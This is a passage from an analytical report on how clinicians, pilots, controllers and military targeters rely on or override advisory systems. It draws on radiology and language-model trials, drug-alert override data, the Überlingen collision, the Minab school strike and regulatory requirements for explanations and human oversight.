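Differences between the experiments could explain why the results of Dratsch and Agarwal seem to contradict each other. Dratsch's radiologists got a single category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, and the striking result concerns only its wrong suggestions. Agarwal's radiologists got probabilities, and their average result covers both right and wrong advice. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch proposed reducing automation bias by showing probabilities and teaching users how a system reasons. Agarwal's radiologists had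 the probabilities, an account of how the developers had built the system, and fifty worked examples, but they still combined the evidence badly, mostly by underusing it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that in most cases either the AI or the radiologist should decide alone. In their calculation for one kind of lung abnormality, radiologists took part in at most 51% of cases, no matter how heavily they weighted missed diagnoses, and usually worked without seeing the AI's prediction. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a similar proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol. An AI that decides alone is no longer an advisory system, and a hospital would have to settle who is responsible for its mistakes.

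### Doctors with language models

Trials of language models have also produced little clear evidence that doctors add to what the AI can do alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the earliest, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the next, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

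The third, by Everett and colleagues in 2026, varied whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but again the doctors and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

*AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased doctors' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Training may not be enough to prevent such effects. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered accuracy despite training in AI literacy.

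One experiment tested whether sources help doctors recognise wrong answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and a textbook and displays the passages it cites. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6%. But these averages conceal a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that didn't:

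| | Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept their right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No passage seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Apparent support was a useful clue to whether CORA was right. In the disagreements where one side was right, CORA was right 84% of the time with apparent support and 67% without it. But the physicians relied almost entirely on this clue when deciding whether to reject an answer. With apparent support, they were only 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and without it, only 1.4 times.

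The physicians also rejected most of the right answers, so the 92% in the table doesn't show good judgement. In the 75 disagreements without apparent support, they ended up right 40 times, and would have been right 50 times if they had always followed CORA. Across all 736 decisions, the published counts imply that CORA was right 644 times and the physicians, with its help, 608 times.

Chanda and colleagues think a passage on the right disease or drug can make a wrong answer look well founded, and may be more dangerous than no source at all. But in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, source links reduced reliance on wrong answers. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Chanda's experiment had no condition without sources. Chanda's physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated the passages more generously. The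 most worrying figure, 8 of 23, comes from very few decisions.

Doctors behave similarly when they judge a model's reasoning rather than its sources. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected one model's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented facts, and marked down its final answer in 49 of those cases. They still trusted 49 of the model's wrong answers, so reading the model's reasoning did not reliably expose its mistakes.

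### When the system is far more accurate

A doctor's judgement can add less to the newest systems. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports a study, published in Science on October 22, 2026, that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Cases in the October 2026 study | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
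|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians had reference materials for the hard cases. They worked without the system's advice, so the study doesn't measure reliance, but it shows how hard it could become to rely on such a system well. If errors are independent, the break-even rule from the theory section requires a physician to be 8.7 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice on the hard cases, and 4.5 times as likely on the emergency cases. Chanda's physicians were only 1.8 times as likely. On the hard cases, even a physician who rejected every wrong diagnosis would have to accept more than 88% of the right ones to do better than always following the system.

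A simulated case also removes an advantage physicians have at the bedside, where they can see how ill the patient looks, feel the abdomen and hear what the family noticed. The case contains only written information, which the system can request as easily as the physician can. In Agarwal's experiment, the clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy, but AI predictions did not. The gap between physician and system may therefore be smaller with real patients, though these figures don't show by how much.

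### From unhurried diagnosis to the control room

Most of these clinicians had time to think. The radiologists in Agarwal's study had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, longer than the 100 seconds available to the controller with two airliners closing head-on. They took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions. Unlike the traffic on a radar screen, an X-ray also stays the same while the radiologist reads the advice.

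Time pressure could change whether operators more often ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In MUFASA, controllers accepted more of the advice in busy traffic than in quiet traffic. If other operators react the same way, the effect of wrong suggestions on clinicians may be a better guide to emergencies than the underuse of advice among unhurried radiologists. Real consequences could have the opposite effect. A wrong diagnosis in these experiments harmed no patient, whereas an operator who will be held responsible for an accident may be slower to give up a plan they understand.

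Correlation neglect seems more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on haste. A controller and an advisory system often use the same radar data and flight plans, just as the radiologist and the AI read the same X-ray. If both are using the same outdated flight plan for aircraft C, their agreement is no more reliable than either of them alone. A controller with only seconds to decide is unlikely to ask where the system got its data.

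Sonographers, who interpret ultrasound images while moving the probe, would be more comparable to controllers than radiologists are. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, found that no experiment comparable to the one on mammography had given sonographers deliberately wrong advice during a live scan.

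## Records from deployed systems, accidents and legal requirements

Hospitals have logged clinicians' responses to computer advice for years. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order against the patient's record and interrupts with an alert if it finds a problem such as an allergy or a dangerous combination. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the doctor, like the controller with the turn and descent, already has a plan when the system flags a problem with it.

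### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override most alerts about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts in general can exceed 90%.

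Some alerts fare much better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about anti-inflammatory painkillers. The alerts concerned patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of them, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40%, so they did not become steadily more dismissive. The published counts imply large differences between groups:

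| Alerts about painkillers | Overridden |
|---|---|
| Patient had taken such a drug before | 845 of 1,412 (60%) |
| Patient had not | 37 of 949 (4%) |
| Patient breaks the drug down somewhat slowly | 778 of 2,019 (39%) |
| Patient breaks the drug down very slowly | 104 of 342 (30%) |
| Clinician worked in emergency medicine | 3 of 75 (4%) |
| Clinician worked in rheumatology | 64 of 112 (57%) |

Clinicians seem to have relied mainly on the patient's history with the drug. That history is relevant, but a patient who took a painkiller for a week without trouble could still be harmed by taking it for months. Reliance on history may also explain the difference between specialties, since rheumatologists probably see many patients who already take these drugs.

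### How false alarms teach people to dismiss true ones

At one large academic hospital, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts*, clinicians can come to override alerts out of habit and miss the important ones. Some air traffic controllers learn to ignore conflict alerts in the same way.

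The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, the remaining 12 per admission would still include the four important ones. One alert in three would then be important, up from one in twelve.

Designers can't always tell which alerts to remove. They often accept more false alarms in order to catch nearly every danger, because a missed warning can be serious. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* notes that physicians disagree about which alerts are safe to drop. It also describes a machine-learning filter that predicted with 91% to 96% accuracy which alerts physicians would override. But the filter was trained on physicians' decisions, whether or not they were right, so if physicians had been dismissing an important warning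 out of habit, the filter would learn to hide it.

### Why a high override rate is not proof of under-reliance

An override rate counts rejections of both wrong and right advice. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review, lists good reasons for an override, including a duplicate message, a known exception and a justified clinical decision. A doctor may also accept the risk and plan to monitor the patient for it.

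Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify the medicines a patient takes at home. The reminder appears if physicians open the task before the pharmacists have finished their part, so an override of it is not evidence about the physician's judgement of drugs.

Someone has to review the cases to find out how many overrides are mistakes. Nanji and colleagues did this for hospital inpatients in 2018. Clinicians had overridden 73% of medication alerts, and the reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides they examined appropriate. That is about 44 appropriate and 29 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts.

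An alert arrives after the doctor has entered an order, so the log records the initial decision needed to calculate RAIR and RSR. If all 27 accepted alerts were right, clinicians followed 27 of 56 right alerts, a RAIR of 0.48. If some of the 27 were needless, RAIR was lower. These clinicians under-relied on the alerts, but the 73% override rate alone was not enough to establish this.

### Two contradictory instructions over Überlingen

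On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. They collided, killing all 71 people on board. The crews had much less time to respond than a doctor, who can usually return to an alert a minute later. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) published its report on the accident in May 2004.

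Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend and leaves them to fly the manoeuvre. TCAS doesn't use AI, but it is an advisory system. The units on two aircraft exchange signals, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. These are the approximate times from the BFU's report:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
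|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller, who has had no reply, repeats the instruction to the Tupolev's crew |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
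| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had begun to descend on the controller's instruction and kept descending. When their copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller couldn't see what TCAS had advised. He was working two positions alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his radar screen. The BFU found that he noticed the conflict too late. It also blamed the air traffic service's management, which had tolerated single staffing at night for years.

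Knowing that TCAS had told the other aircraft to descend as well would have settled the disagreement in the cockpit. A spoken message could convey this in three seconds, but the Tupolev's crew would have had to take it in between alarms and radio calls, weigh it against instructions from a controller they assumed had complete information, and reverse a manoeuvre already under way, all within 36 seconds. They also had no clear guidance on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The BFU found the international and company rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important protection.

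A fixed rule settles in advance which instruction pilots follow when TCAS and the controller conflict. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS regardless of the controller's instructions, and the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures accordingly in 2003. A controller who learns that a crew is responding to TCAS stops giving that crew instructions to change course or altitude.

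Pilots have good reason to follow TCAS over the controller. TCAS updates its data about once a second, several times as often as a radar screen, and doesn't depend on a radio call getting through. It also coordinates the two aircraft, so one crew's decision to override it affects the other. In most of the disagreements described so far, an operator who rejects correct advice makes only their own decision worse. Over Überlingen, however, the Boeing's descent was correct only if the Tupolev climbed. Pilots who decide case by case whether to follow TCAS therefore make it less safe for other pilots to obey it.

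The rule's drawback is that pilots must also follow most of the system's mistakes, since they may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft. This is the policy, described in the theory section, of always following the system. It makes sense when the system is much more accurate than a crew can be in half a minute. It would make less sense for a controller considering a descent five minutes ahead, who has time to look up aircraft C's latest instructions.

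### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 teachers.

The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and speeds up target selection. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and over-reliance on Maven.

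According to this account, US databases listed the site as a military facility, although walls and a separate entrance appear to have separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. The military fed the listing into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag out-of-date records, though it isn't clear why.

One analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst's note was in a tool not linked to the targeting database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published a letter asking why the military kept revalidating the school as a target after that.

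According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency".

Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data. In March, some officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it.

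These accounts imply different faults in the interface. If the platform displayed warnings and officials dismissed them, the problem resembles the hospital alerts, and the remedy might be a warning that requires a reason to bypass. If users took the absence of a warning from Maven to mean that the records were current, the problem resembles the ambiguous silence of a critiquing system, and the remedy would be to display the age of each record and list the checks the system had not made. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in one system and the recommendation in another. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work.

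The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, when O'Connor's article appeared. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections. A CNN report carried by the television station KEYT said that an intelligence review that normally starts immediately after a notable strike had not begun by early July.

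A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. These findings concern legal responsibility and don't establish what Maven displayed or how anyone used it.

The published evidence therefore can't show that over-reliance on AI caused the strike. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether an officer would have rejected the site without Maven's recommendation. The database already listed it as military, so a person working from the same records might well have chosen it too. Schemmer and colleagues would not count such a case as over-reliance. There is also no public record of what explanation, if any, came with the recommendation.

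Other factors could have caused the same error. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to confirm them. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

### What regulators require of an explanation

Regulators in aviation, medicine and across the EU have written rules on what people need in order to oversee AI advisory systems. The rules use different terms and cover different products.

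The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates operational explainability, for the people who use a system, from development explainability, for its designers and auditors. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* quotes EASA's definition of explainability as providing "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to fit the detail to the user's expertise and the timing to the urgency of the task. In November 2025 it proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI that build on this guidance.

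For the turn and descent, this means the display has to name aircraft C early enough for the controller to act and briefly enough to read. An explanation that arrives after the deadline fails EASA's definition, however good it is. But the definition concerns how the system produced its result, so a developer could meet much of it with a clear, timely trace based on C's old flight plan. To help the controller catch the error, the display also has to show how old the plan is.

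Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires instructions for deployers, the organisations that use a system. These must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and must help deployers interpret its output. Article 14 requires human oversight. As Gaube and colleagues note, the Act treats oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't remove. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

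A manual could satisfy much of Article 13 and still be no use to an operator during an alarm. Even if the instructions for a grid assistant mention that it has no access to maintenance records, the operator needs an on-screen reminder when the assistant recommends switching power through a substation under repair. Article 14 addresses the operator's situation more directly. In practice, it calls for a visible way to reject the advice and enough evidence about the case to know when to reject it. Neither article requires a contrastive explanation.

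Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it well enough that the person and system together outperform either alone. The experiments described earlier suggest that few interfaces achieve the third. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poor oversight arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

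The original text of the Act applied these rules to listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on those dates in May 2026.

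The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in electricity supply and road traffic, but not air traffic control. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when writing aviation rules. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so a European equivalent of Maven would fall outside both articles.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is exempt from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the recommendation itself. The Act requires this only of software that uses the exemption. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the systems in the radiology experiments would need FDA authorisation even if their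 explanations were excellent.

FDA guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data and studies behind it, and the patient information it used, noting anything missing or unexpected. Of the three sets of rules, this guidance is the most direct request for what this report calls a justification. To meet it, a program recommending an antibiotic would have to show the guideline it followed and the kidney test it used, and ideally point out that the test was four days old.

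Under the guidance, software that advises on time-critical decisions is also regulated as a device, because a clinician has no time to review the basis for its advice. The developer must give the FDA evidence that the software is safe and effective. Aviation dealt with the same shortage of time by giving TCAS precedence over air traffic control instructions. In both cases, people examine the system's reliability beforehand because an operator can't examine its reasoning during an emergency.

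None of these rules sets a minimum RAIR or RSR. A developer can show that an explanation is available, timely and understandable without showing that it helps operators reject more wrong advice. The physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues could review the passages behind each answer, but they still gave up right answers for wrong ones that seemed supported.

### What incident records leave out

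The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and developers to report serious incidents. Such records can reveal how a failure happened. The BFU used the flight recorders and radio tapes from Überlingen to reconstruct the disagreement almost to the second, and its report identified a missing rule that no laboratory experiment had been designed to find. A single case can be enough to reveal such a gap. A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. Dozens of people were hurt, but the international rules had not changed by the time of the Überlingen collision.

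Incident records are a poor guide to how often each kind of error occurs, because investigators select cases by their outcome. When a controller rightly rejects a needless descent, the aircraft fly on and nobody writes a report. The operator from the theory section, with a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.7, would produce these results in 1,000 decisions with the 90% accurate system:

| | Operator decides correctly | Operator makes an error | Error rate |
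|---|---|---|---|
| Only the system is right (180 cases) | 144 | 36 (under-reliance) | 20% |
| Only the operator is right (80 cases) | 56 | 24 (over-reliance) | 30% |

This operator is more likely to err when the advice is wrong than when it is right. An archive of every error and nothing else couldn't show this, because it would leave out the 200 disagreements that ended well. It would contain 36 cases of under-reliance and 24 of over-reliance, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the operator's main fault is ignoring good advice.

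Differences in severity also bias the records. If most wrong advice leads only to a needless descent that wastes some fuel, hardly any over-reliance will reach the archive, while a missed descent that brings two aircraft too close will lead to an investigation. In a hospital the bias could run the other way, since the log records when a doctor overrides an alert but may show no sign of a mistake when a doctor gives up a good treatment because of a false one.

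Investigators also know what happened at Minab, which makes a record that the military had not updated for years look like an obvious warning. The same database may contain many old records that are still accurate, so investigators would need to know how many other old records were wrong to judge whether a record's age was a useful clue.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Hospitals can already do this by having reviewers draw a random sample of alerts, including accepted ones and those after which nothing happened, and judge each response by what the clinician could have known at the time. A control room could do the same if its software recorded the operator's first plan, the advice, the explanation on the screen and the final decision. Such logs are most likely to lack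 the first plan.
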